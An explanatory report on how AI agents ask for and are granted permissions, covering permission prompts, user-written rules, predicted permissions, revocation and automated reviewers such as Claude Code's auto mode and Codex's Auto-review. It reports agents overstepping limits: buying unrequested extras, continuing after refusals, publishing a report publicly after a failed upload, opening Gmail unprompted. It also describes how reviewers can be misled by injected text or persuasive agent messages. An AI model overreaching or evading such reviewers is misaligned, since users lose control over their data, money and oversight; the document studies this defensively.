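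The evidence supports using friction rarely and designing it to make the user notice the fact that matters. Before an agent sends money to a new recipient, the user could type the recipient's name. Before it permanently deletes a folder, she could type the number of files in it. Typing "yes" or waiting for a countdown would slow her down without making her read anything. Swiping takes less effort than typing and gets faster with practice. In one experiment, the median time fell from 37 seconds on the first dialog to under five seconds, but a delay of three to four seconds remained.

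### The buttons, and what "no" means

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues observe in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that people may choose whichever button lets them continue, especially if they don't understand the risk. In most agent prompts that button is "Allow". The layout can at least prevent accidental approval. If the user can't reverse an action, pressing Enter or closing the window should leave it on hold. The approving button should name the effect, such as "Send invoice rows", instead of "OK" or "Continue".

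None of the experiments above varied which button was preselected, so the case for a safe default rests on reasoning. A safe default keeps a stray keypress from approving a request, but its benefit is probably modest. If "Don't send" is preselected and nearly every request is harmless, the user will soon learn to move to the other button without reading.

Shorter text may help, though the evidence is thin. In the installation experiment, one version of the dialog shortened the two options to "install the software" and "cancel the installation" and moved the risk warning to a separate line. With this version, 77% installed the genuine software and 48% installed the fake, a wider gap than with the plain dialog. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues judged that it performed relatively poorly and did not retest it, presumably because almost half the people still installed the fake.

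The option to refuse also needs clearer wording, because an agent will often look for another way to finish its task. One practitioner in the interviews had refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent stopped asking but carried on, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had meant to set. Salerno and colleagues contrast a ban on reading a password file with a ban on anything that requires the password. Under the first ban, the agent may reasonably try another way to do the task, but under the second it should stop.

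"Deny" alone doesn't tell the agent which of these the user meant. In the invoice case, the prompt could offer "Don't send this file" and "Never send invoice rows to the auditor". If the user chose the first, the agent could prepare a file of totals and ask again. The second choice would have to apply to every later step of the task, including steps that use another tool or a renamed copy of the file.

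## Permissions granted in advance

A standing rule, such as "Never send invoice rows to the auditor", requires no attention from the user after she sets it. But she has to set it before she knows which actions it will cover, so she may allow too much, forbid something she needs, or postpone the decision by choosing "ask".

Users can give permission in advance in several ways, shown here with examples from the airport errand.

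| Form | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | "The agent may use the email tool" | Covers every message to every recipient |
| Remembered answer | "Don't ask again", clicked after the first ride | Later rides may differ from the first |
| Rule by consequence | "Ask before spending money" | Treats the requested ride and the unrequested insurance alike |
| Limited grant | "One ride, up to $70, until Friday night" | Takes effort to write, and blocks a reasonable $75 ride |
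| Predicted permission | Software infers from past answers that the agent may read the calendar | The prediction may be wrong |
| Permission implied by an act | Dragging an invoice into the chat lets the agent read that file | Covers only what the user does herself |

### From a sentence to an enforced limit

Suppose the traveller types "You can look at my calendar this week." For this sentence to limit the agent, software must turn it into a condition it can test, such as read access to one calendar from Monday to Sunday, and check each tool call against that condition. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) classifies 21 proposed systems by how they handle these stages. A system can appear in more than one row.

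| Stage | Approach | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the rule | The user states nothing | 5 |
| | Ordinary language | 6 |
| | A choice from a fixed list | 5 |
| | Labels such as "private" and "public" | 3 |
| | Structured rules or program code | 3 |
| Translating it | A model predicts the rule from the request or context | 7 |
| | A model converts what the user wrote | 4 |
| | A fixed program converts it | 2 |
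| | The software uses the user's choice unchanged | 9 |
| | No translation | 1 |
| Enforcing it | Fixed program code checks each action | 12 |
| | A model judges actions or writes the checks | 7 |
| | The user judges actions as they come up | 3 |
| | The tool's maker supplies the check, or there is none | 2 |

Users can state rules most easily in ordinary language, but such rules are among the hardest to translate into a form that a system can enforce. "This week" might end on Friday or Sunday, and "my calendar" might include one that a colleague shares. Fixed program code gives the same answer to the same action every time, but it will also enforce a mistranslated rule. Only two of the six systems that accept ordinary language use such code to enforce the translated rule.

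Michael and Roesner found that researchers pursue three goals: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. None of the 21 systems they examined fully achieves all three.

If a model translates a user's request into a permission, she can catch mistakes by checking the result before it takes effect. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system in which she could request access to her July calendar, for example, then review and change the formal permission the model produces. If the system later refuses an action, it shows which permission is missing. This helps her restart a stalled task, but it also makes widening the agent's access the obvious next step, even if the agent doesn't need it.

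To enforce a rule about consequences, such as "never delete anything", software needs a list of which tools delete things. Yan used a language model to classify tools by their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 tools not used to tune its instructions, the model matched human judges on a tool's main action 90% of the time, but on its complete set of actions only 69%.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain classifications to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the share of needless interruptions to 7%. These tests used ordinary tool descriptions, so a tool whose maker had disguised its purpose would probably get past the rules more often. The model also classifies each tool as a whole, so it can't distinguish an email to a colleague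 from one to a stranger.

### What people did with their own rules

Even with a perfect translation, users have to choose useful rules. In August 2026 Yan tested whether people do this, with 113 participants in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

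One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an automated reviewer that allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of consequence (spending, sending or publishing, deletion and private data). Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically. All groups saw the same descriptions of the actions. Yan classified the actions by hand beforehand, so software errors could not affect the result.

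| | Per-action approval | Automated review with referral | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approval rate for overreach at the prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the per-action group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

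The rules settled few decisions in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for everything. The whole group faced 245 cases of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the user. People approved 133 of those 199, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

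The popularity of "ask" explains why people still saw so many prompts, but not why they approved so much. An "ask" rule should protect users about as well as per-action approval, because they see the same question. If the rule-writers had approved overreach at the per-action group's rate of 40.3%, they would have blocked about 61% of it, slightly more than that group did.

The rule-writers' approval rate at the prompt may be inflated because they saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask". Someone who forbade access to private data, for example, never had the chance to refuse it at a prompt. But this selection can explain only part of the gap, because even if the rule-writers had refused all 46 actions that their "allow" and "never" rules settled, they would have approved 54% of all overreach, well above the other groups.

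Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because a user may still want an overreach action when the agent suggests it. All 31 rule-writers who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, as did more than 80% of the people in the other groups. The gap remains when this call is excluded, with approval rates of 61% for the rule-writers, 32% for the per-action group and 40% for the group with the reviewer.

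The experiment can't show the reason, but people who had set rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk. The small number of prompts is a weaker explanation, because people with the automated reviewer saw about as many and approved less. The reviewer group's instructions said that the agent would ask when it was unsure, which may have made them more suspicious of its questions, but the per-action group had no such hint and approved even less.

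Yan also recruited some people later and assigned them only to the rules group. Random assignment had initially put 16 people in that group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others. Among the initial participants, the rule-writers blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the per-action group and 19.0 points less than the reviewer group, so the later recruits did not create the result. But random assignment with equal odds would rarely leave one group so small. If more people dropped out when they had to write rules, those who stayed may have differed from people in the other groups.

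The people who wrote rules did not notice that their protection was weaker. All three groups reported feeling in control on a seven-point scale. The groups did not differ reliably in their ratings of control, effort, uncertainty, understanding or willingness to use the design.

### Why "ask" is so attractive

In this experiment, "ask" was often the sensible choice. The agent needed to book a $35 ride, but it also tried to buy $12 insurance and a $25 lounge pass. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy all three.

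Yan suggests rules that depend on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. A spending limit would have failed here because any limit high enough for the ride would also have covered each extra. A rule that allowed payments only to the ride company would have permitted the ride and blocked the extras. More detailed rules help only if the user can tell which detail matters, and she may not know that before the agent tries to buy something.

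The broad categories were only one reason people chose "ask". Both private-data actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Yet only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". The people who chose "ask" didn't know what would come up that day, and may have been thinking of cases where they would want the agent to read something private.

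But people's later decisions did not always match what they had wanted earlier. Before the simulated day, they had answered questions about similar actions. When someone had said "never" to a kind of overreach but then set the rule to "ask", they approved the action in 24 of 56 cases. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but if a user already knows that she never wants something, "ask" still lets the agent seek her approval for it.

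Yan proposes that the settings screen preview which actions an "ask" rule would send back to the user and estimate how often. For the simulated day, it could have displayed "Ask before spending money: about 3 questions today". This would at least make clear that choosing "ask" means the user will have more decisions to make.

Rules can also save time if people keep them. Judging from Yan's totals, writing the four rules took about half a minute per person. That used up much of the time saved on prompts in a single day, and the remaining difference of 12.9 seconds from per-action approval was not reliable. On a second day, the user wouldn't have to write the rules again unless the first day had convinced her to change them.

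### How remembered answers become too broad

"Don't ask again" avoids the separate setup by turning the answer to one prompt into a rule. Since version 6, Android has asked the user when an app first requests a certain kind of data and applied the answer to later requests.

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) studied how well people's first answers to permission requests predict their later ones. About once a day, over an average of 32 days, they used a prompt on the phone to ask 131 Android users whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. In a simulation based on these responses, the first answer matched later ones about 84% of the time.

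This figure combines two different groups. About half (53%) allowed or refused nearly everything, and their first answer was right 93% of the time. The other 47% varied their answers, partly according to whether they could see that the app was running, and their first answer was right only 64% of the time. A remembered answer therefore works best for people who would always give the same answer. The questions were hypothetical, since refusing did not block any data, so real refusals might have followed a different pattern.

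An agent may use one tool for many purposes, so a user's first answers could suit later uses even less well. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for comparing permission designs and tests six permission assistants on simulated users. One feature turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary of the result, a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. For example, a user who lets the agent send her itinerary to her roommate may be happy with "share travel plans with my roommate", but not with "share travel plans with my contacts".

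Brigham and colleagues found that user input improved privacy and security, and that no single design was best in every context. Simulated users let researchers test many combinations easily, but they can't show whether a real person would notice that a proposed rule was too broad. A user who wants to get back to work may accept whatever wording the software offers.

Coding agents have a further problem, because a narrow rule soon stops matching the commands they run. Suppose a user allows the exact command `python rename_photos.py`. The next day the agent writes `rename_receipts.py`, and she gets another prompt, so she allows every command that starts with `python`. The prompts stop, but Python can run any program the agent writes, so the agent can now do almost anything that the sandbox allows, even though the rule looks like permission to use one tool.

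Such rules are common. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that allows some shell commands. (The shell is the program that runs developers' text commands.) Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which it describes as "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every command.

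Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users had given the agent practically unlimited use of the shell, including nearly everyone who had written a rule. In the second, the figure is about 24% of active users, which is still too many to blame on a few careless people.

The company also reports that 62% of users had at least once used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is less informative because it combines people who switched off every prompt with people who allowed a single harmless command. None of these figures measures harm, and some users may have run the agent in a sandbox, where broad rules could do little damage.

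When Claude Code's automated reviewer is on, the application suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so the agent can't use them to avoid review. The rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode. A user who turns off automated review to check commands herself may therefore get fewer checks than before.

To keep remembered answers narrow, an interface could offer "this script" or "scripts I have reviewed in this folder" after the photo command, and leave "anything in Python" to a settings page with a warning. Yan describes Conleash, a research system that reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and the values it receives. An interface could also test a proposed rule against the agent's recent actions and show the result, for example, "This rule would have allowed 2 commands that you refused last week."

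### Predicting the user's answer

Software can also learn from many decisions instead of turning one into a rule. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data in a task, such as a passport number for a flight booking, people chose to always share it, share it once, refuse once or never share it. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier answers, their background and the choices of people with similar preferences.

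| How the software was used | Requests it answered | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Predict every answer | 100% | 85.1% |
| Predict every answer, with no past decisions from the user | 100% | 66.9% |
| Predict only when highly confident | 25.9% | 94.4% |

People had allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so software that always shared would have been 69% accurate. The 85.1% accuracy is a real improvement on that. For a new user, the software scored slightly below 69%, although it did refuse some of the requests that people had refused. Past decisions on one to four tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

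When the software predicted every answer, it would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to keep private and withheld 14.8% of the data they were willing to share. The rates are similar, but the two errors can have very different consequences. If the software withholds a flight date, the user can supply it a moment later, but she can't take back a passport number that it has shared.

If the software predicted only when confident, it would make fewer of these errors, but it would settle only about 26 of every 100 requests, with one or two mistakes, and the user would have to answer the other 74. Its accuracy also varied widely by type of data. It was always right about hobbies but right only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where it usually withheld information that people would have shared. It wrongly shared 28.6% of the employment details that people wanted to keep private.

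The test also counted only "always" and "never" as correct answers, leaving out the "once" answers, which on average made up more than half of people's responses. So the 85.1% figure applies to decisions that people were willing to settle in advance. It is weak evidence about cases where they wanted to decide again, which is what Yan's participants chose for most of their rules.

Software can correctly predict a user's answer and still make a choice that is bad for her. Wu and colleagues sometimes had the assistant request data that the task did not need. When people mistakenly thought the data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. Software that learned from those answers would repeat their mistake faster, without showing a prompt that might make the user reconsider.

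Wijesekera and colleagues reported better results on Android. Their software used details such as the type of data, whether the app was visible and how the user had answered before, and it asked the user when it was uncertain. Its accuracy is given as 96.8% in the abstract and 95% in the introduction, both well above the 84% for remembering first answers.

These results are not directly comparable with the 85.1% for agents. The Android study covered ten types of permission, and about half the users nearly always gave the same answer. The agent study covered 142 types of data, and an agent in use will encounter new ones. Wijesekera and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to trick the software. An attacker using prompt injection could make a request that resembles ones the user usually allows, so a confident prediction that the user would allow an action doesn't prove that the action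 is safe.

### Permission through the user's own act

Users sometimes show what they want before the software would ask for permission. In 2012, Roesner and colleagues proposed user-driven access control, in which an ordinary action in an app also grants the permission it needs. For example, pressing a camera button gives the app access to the camera for that photo, without a separate prompt. The operating system has to control the button, because otherwise an app could disguise it as something else.

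An agent's host application could also infer permissions from what the user selects. If the user drags an invoice into the chat, the agent may read that invoice but not the rest of the folder. If she picks her roommate from a list of contacts, the agent may message the roommate about the current task. She makes these specific choices as part of her work, so she does not have to predict anything or learn a set of rules.

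The application must derive the permission from the user's action. If the agent can write a button's label, it may put "Continue" on a button that grants access to the user's whole inbox. If the user drops an invoice into the chat, the agent should be allowed to read it but not to follow any instructions in it, because the invoice may contain hidden ones.

Wijesekera and colleagues point out that tying every sensitive request to a button is practically impossible on a phone, because apps make too many requests (about one every six seconds in their data) and many legitimate ones happen without any action by the user. Agents face a similar limit, since people use them to avoid doing each step themselves. The traveller can choose the calendar and the ride company, but the agent may find out only later that it also needs to contact the airline. The method works best for the files, people and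 accounts that a user can name at the start.

### Ending a permission

A permission that suits one task can be dangerous in the next. Yet Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 systems they examined clearly let users change or revoke permissions after setting them, and two of those six allow changes only between sessions. Two other systems update their rules based on users' answers, without letting users prevent or reverse the update. If a user clicks "Allow" by mistake, the software may keep treating that as her preference.

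Commercial agents generally do better at letting users change their settings, but users may still be unable to revoke access completely. When Michael and Roesner tried Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, a new session did not inherit access to a folder, but reopening an old session restored that session's access. They found no way to remove that access permanently within the app.

Overlapping permissions cause a similar problem. Suppose one permission covers the user's October calendar and another covers the whole year. If she removes the October permission, the agent can still read October under the other one. *AC4A* leaves users to manage such overlaps. An interface could instead let her select "October calendar", see every permission that covers it, and revoke all access to it. If she wants the agent to keep access to the rest of the year, the software should narrow the broader permission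 for her.

If permissions expire, users don't need to remember old ones. Someone who grants two permissions a week and never removes any will have 104 after a year. If each one ended after 30 days, she would have about nine at any time. The application could end a permission when the task is done, such as access to the calendar once the ride is booked, or on a set date, such as access to a client's folder on the day the contract ends.

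If permissions expire sooner, the agent has to ask the user for approval more often. A product could reduce these requests by renewing a permission each time the agent uses it, so that only unused permissions expire. But an agent under an attacker's influence could then extend its own access by using it. Renewal through use may be acceptable for reading a project folder, but permission to spend money or send private data should end on a fixed date. Yan's rules lasted one simulated day, so the experiment can't show whether people would review their rules over several months or renew them by habit.

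A list of current permissions should show what each one covers, when the agent last used it and when it expires. It should also show what the agent has already read or sent, because revoking access stops future actions but does not recover a file that has left the computer.

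## When a machine reviews the agent's actions

Standing rules settle the cases that users foresee, and "ask" rules turn many of the others into permission prompts. An automated reviewer can answer most of these prompts in the user's place. Users then see far fewer prompts, but they also have to keep track of the decisions a machine makes for them.

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. When it launched in March 2026, it was available only on Team plans and an administrator had to approve its use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code.

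### From proposed action to block

Anthropic describes a case from its own offices. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, the upload failed, and Claude's next idea was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's current documentation gives the order in which Claude Code deals with a proposed action like this:

1. The application checks the user's standing rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule triggers a prompt, and a narrow allow rule usually lets the action run.
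2. If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit most files in the project folder without review.
3. The reviewer judges nearly everything else, including most commands and network requests. Publishing the report belongs here.
4. If the reviewer allows the action, it runs without a prompt. If the reviewer blocks it, the agent receives a reason and the user gets a notification.
5. The agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. In the case of the report, the user got a prompt asking what to do next.
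6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves a prompted action.

Three blocks in a row are unlikely to be independent mistakes. In March, Anthropic reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, three independent mistakes in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries. Usually the blocks will share a cause. Either the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, or the reviewer lacks context, such as the fact that a server belongs to the user's company. The user could tell these apart more easily if the returning prompt listed all three blocked actions, not just the latest.

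When an agent runs unattended, there may be no one to prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. Now it skips the blocked action and lets the agent continue, so the user may return to a job that looks finished but is incomplete.

OpenAI's Codex relies more heavily on the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Codex agent that reviews only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, mostly because they go beyond the sandbox. The paper illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of the 720 and blocked seven. The agent found a safer way in four of the blocked cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

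| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests that would otherwise wait for a person |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and standing instructions, and the agent's actions | A shortened transcript, including the agent's messages and tool results |
| After repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in total | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
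| How the user can overrule it | Mark the action for a retry, or approve it by name in a message | Approve one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again |

The Codex details date from May 2026, and OpenAI had released a newer version of the reviewer by early August.

The second row reflects a disagreement about how much the reviewer should see. Claude Code doesn't send its reviewer the results of earlier tool calls, so hostile text in a web page or file can't influence the verdict directly. Anthropic also removed the agent's own messages, because an agent might talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Without this material, the reviewer can't tell, for example, whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" looked up that ID or made it up. Codex's reviewer can see where the ID came from, but it also reads everything else the tools returned, including any hostile text.

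### How many dangerous actions the reviewers catch

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same 1,053 commands (937). It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so 110 got past both. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People working on their own projects might catch more.

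Anthropic does not say how many different commands the testers saw. If it used a few dozen, the 89% reflects the reviewer's performance on only those cases, regardless of how many people took part. Anthropic also does not report the rate of false blocks for this experiment. The commands were "clearly dangerous", while real mistakes are often less obvious.

The company's March test used more realistic cases, taken from employees' real sessions. The reviewer missed nine of 52 overreaching actions, or 17% (95% confidence interval about 9% to 30%). The set includes only actions that employees refused at the time or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. AmPermBench, an independent benchmark from April 2026, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found far more misses than the company had reported.

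Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer using some of the synthetic cases with which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had attacked it. On cases Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An update can therefore make a reviewer better on average but worse at something a particular user relied on.

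Anthropic also compared real sessions in auto mode with those using manual approval, all from May and June 2026 and graded by a model on the company's 10-point harm scale. Serious harm (7 or more) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manual approval sessions.

These percentages cover only the sessions Anthropic graded, which its safety software had already flagged and which came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. If each mode had produced ten seriously harmful sessions, but the software had flagged 417 sessions in auto mode and 159 in manual mode, the rates would be 2.4% and 6.3% despite the equal harm. Anthropic does not report how many sessions the software flagged in each mode, or whether people checked the model's grades.

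The sessions were not randomised either. Users mostly chose auto mode themselves in those months, and they may have used it for different work. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't remove these biases. The analysis is consistent with auto mode being safer in practice, but the tester experiment is better evidence that it catches more than inattentive people do.

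OpenAI's figures have a different weakness. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's users had approved themselves, so it rarely gets in the way. But using users' approvals as the standard is a problem because tired users approve dangerous things. Auto-review blocked 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it and that it does not review what the agent does inside the sandbox.

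Both companies compare the automated reviewer with people who have largely stopped reading approval requests. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and the company still recommends personal review of important changes to live systems. Willison cites the 11% that auto mode missed and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can do harm. OpenAI combines the two approaches internally. It requires the sandbox, blocks destinations it does not want Codex to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

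### Settings that suggested more control than they gave

Users can't judge an automated reviewer if they don't know it exists. Between late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents from the user's side: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode (which controls a remote browser), and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex. Where an agent offered permissions, they granted a few, requested tasks under each setting, then revoked access and tried again.

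The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

They conclude that an automated reviewer was deciding without telling the user. That is plausible, but the software is closed. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request, which is weak evidence of how the software works. Creating a draft does little harm because nobody receives it until someone sends it, so a product could sensibly create drafts without asking. But according to the label, users would decide. They had to block the tool altogether to be sure that Claude would not use it without their approval.

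The same walkthrough found no way to revoke folder access in old Claude Cowork sessions. Codex had a clear switch for automated review, off by default, but it covered every tool in the session, so a user could not leave file changes to the reviewer and approve emails herself. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, with no way to approve in advance, while its agent mode had no permission settings and opened Gmail without prompting the user.

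The walkthrough covers a few tasks per agent, so it can show that a setting failed but not how often. The products have also changed. Anthropic merged Claude's chat and Cowork for Pro and Max subscribers in September and extended the merged version to companies in October, according to its *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

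The October change makes automated review an announced mode in more products, which partly addresses the complaint about hidden decisions. It is unclear from the announcement whether "Needs approval" now always produces a question, or whether users can revoke access in old sessions. Claude Code users can already avoid the problem with Codex's switch by keeping auto mode on and writing an ask rule for a particular command, such as one that publishes code. The reviewer then can't approve that command for them.

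### Showing who decides

An interface should show at all times whether a person, a model or nobody is checking the agent's actions. Claude Code displays "auto mode on" in its status bar throughout a terminal session. It explains the new default only once, in an easily missed notice at the top of the first affected session.

The names of permission modes also matter. The menu in Claude's browser extension used to offer "Ask before acting" and "Act without asking", which Anthropic has renamed "Manually approve" and "Skip all approvals". The menu also has "Automatically approve", in which Claude reviews each action for safety. "Act without asking" would have described both this mode and "Skip all approvals", in which nothing checks the actions.

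Switching modes should be a separate decision from approving a command. Some of Claude Code's permission prompts include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the current command and hands most later ones to the reviewer. Someone in a hurry may accept the switch just to get the command approved. The interface could let the user approve the command first and offer the switch later, when nothing is waiting for their approval.

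One Codex customer learned about the reviewer from a chart of model usage. In a forum post titled *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, the customer asked what set it off, whether it counted against paid limits and how to turn it off. One post doesn't show that the confusion is common, but the interface could have shown the answers to all three questions next to the chart.

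A mode's rules can also change while its name stays the same. In March, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch (the version everyone shares) among the actions auto mode blocked. The reviewer now normally allows this in the project the user is working on. Someone who turned on auto mode in spring because it protected the main branch would need a notice such as "Auto mode no longer blocks changes to your main branch. Do you want it to ask you first?"

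### Which actions still need a person

The user also needs to know which decisions she will still have to make. In Claude Code, these include any action covered by an ask rule, the first attempt to read a file outside the project folder, and the use of tools whose makers require the user to answer personally.

Claude Duet, an agent for small businesses that Anthropic previewed in October 2026, sets more of these limits in advance. Automated systems review its proposed actions, and the agent is also designed to ask before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes anything, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. Trading securities and some other high-risk actions remain restricted even if the user approves them.

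Duet's list is short enough to remember, and it covers actions that users often can't take back. But it may produce many prompts, since a busy agent sends a lot of messages. Claude Code's approach leaves more to the reviewer and requires users to write their own exceptions, which many won't do. For people without a technical background, a short fixed list is probably the better starting point, with an option to turn off prompts for cases such as messages to colleagues.

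Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push until I review", Claude Code's reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges them acceptable. This is stronger than Summer Yue's request to OpenClaw, because a second model enforces it. But the reviewer reads the restriction from the conversation at each check, so compaction can still delete it. The interface could detect such restrictions and offer to save them as rules.

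### Explaining a block and contesting it

Most blocks will probably be mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the reviewer performs as it did in March. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about one block in six would prevent harm. That is far better than the earlier estimate for people with a good prompt, where 1% of refusals were useful, but users still need a quick way to correct mistaken blocks.

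To do that, users have to know what the reviewer blocked. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, in September 2026 the notice in Claude Code usually showed only the tool's name and the words "Blocked by classifier" ("classifier" is Anthropic's term for its reviewer). The list of blocked actions described each command in the agent's own words, so users relied on the agent's account of an action that the reviewer had judged unsafe.

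By late October, Anthropic had improved both. Users can now read the command itself below the list, and the reason can include the name of the rule that the action broke, such as "Production Deploy". But the name alone doesn't explain enough to someone who doesn't know what the rule covers. For the report in Anthropic's offices, a fuller notice might read: "Blocked: publish the report on a public website. Rule: company data must stay inside the company. The upload to your internal drive failed."

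The notice should also show whether the reviewer judged the action unsafe or failed to reach a decision. When Claude Code's reviewer gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action, which is the safe choice. It labels these failures differently in the conversation, but may leave them out of the notifications and the list of blocked actions. Codex tells its agent that a timeout doesn't prove an action unsafe. Users need the same information, because the sensible response to a failure is to try again later rather than change a rule.

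A user who disagrees with a block in Claude Code can mark the action for a retry, add a lasting exception, or approve the action in her next message. The message has to be precise, so "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a project) doesn't lift the block unless it also names the branch. Anthropic found in March that most of the misses it examined came from treating a vague request, such as "Clean up the PR" (a pull request), as consent to more than it covered. Requiring precise wording reduces that error, but the user has to guess which detail is missing. A button labeled "Allow force-push to the branch login-fix, once" would supply that detail.

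Some blocks should be harder to override. Claude Code's reviewer will not approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, whatever the user writes, so she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Codex lets a user approve one retry of a blocked action, but its reviewer checks the retry and can block it again.

Easy retries could bring back the habitual approval that the reviewer was meant to prevent. If five in six blocks are mistakes, users will learn that "Retry" is usually the right answer, just as they learned to click "Allow". Giving the reviewer better context would reduce false blocks. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft a description of the company's servers and storage so that the reviewer stops treating them as unfamiliar. Users can only accept or discard the whole draft, but each line widens what the agent may do, so line-by-line approval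 would be safer.

### Whether fewer prompts restore attention

Supporters of automated review argue that people who see fewer prompts will read them more carefully. Anthropic's testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, which fits that argument. But even early in the session they refused only about 17%, and showing fewer prompts can at best restore that early level of attention.

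A reviewer may also change which prompts people see. If one block in six is justified, a prompt about a blocked action deserves much more attention than an ordinary one. The baggage-screening experiments suggest that users would also notice more of the actions that should be blocked.

Yan's experiment, the most direct test of the argument, gives it little support. People whose machine reviewer cut their prompts from 18 to 10 approved a slightly larger share of the overreaching actions they were asked about than people who saw every action. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a programmer who would otherwise answer hundreds.

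The counterargument is that people who rarely check anything lose the habit and the skill. In OpenAI's example, interruptions fell from 720 to three. At the software company Gusto, about one session in ten included a blocked action. A user who is interrupted this rarely gets little practice. She may also assume that the reviewer has caught everything important, and the actions it missed never appear on her screen.

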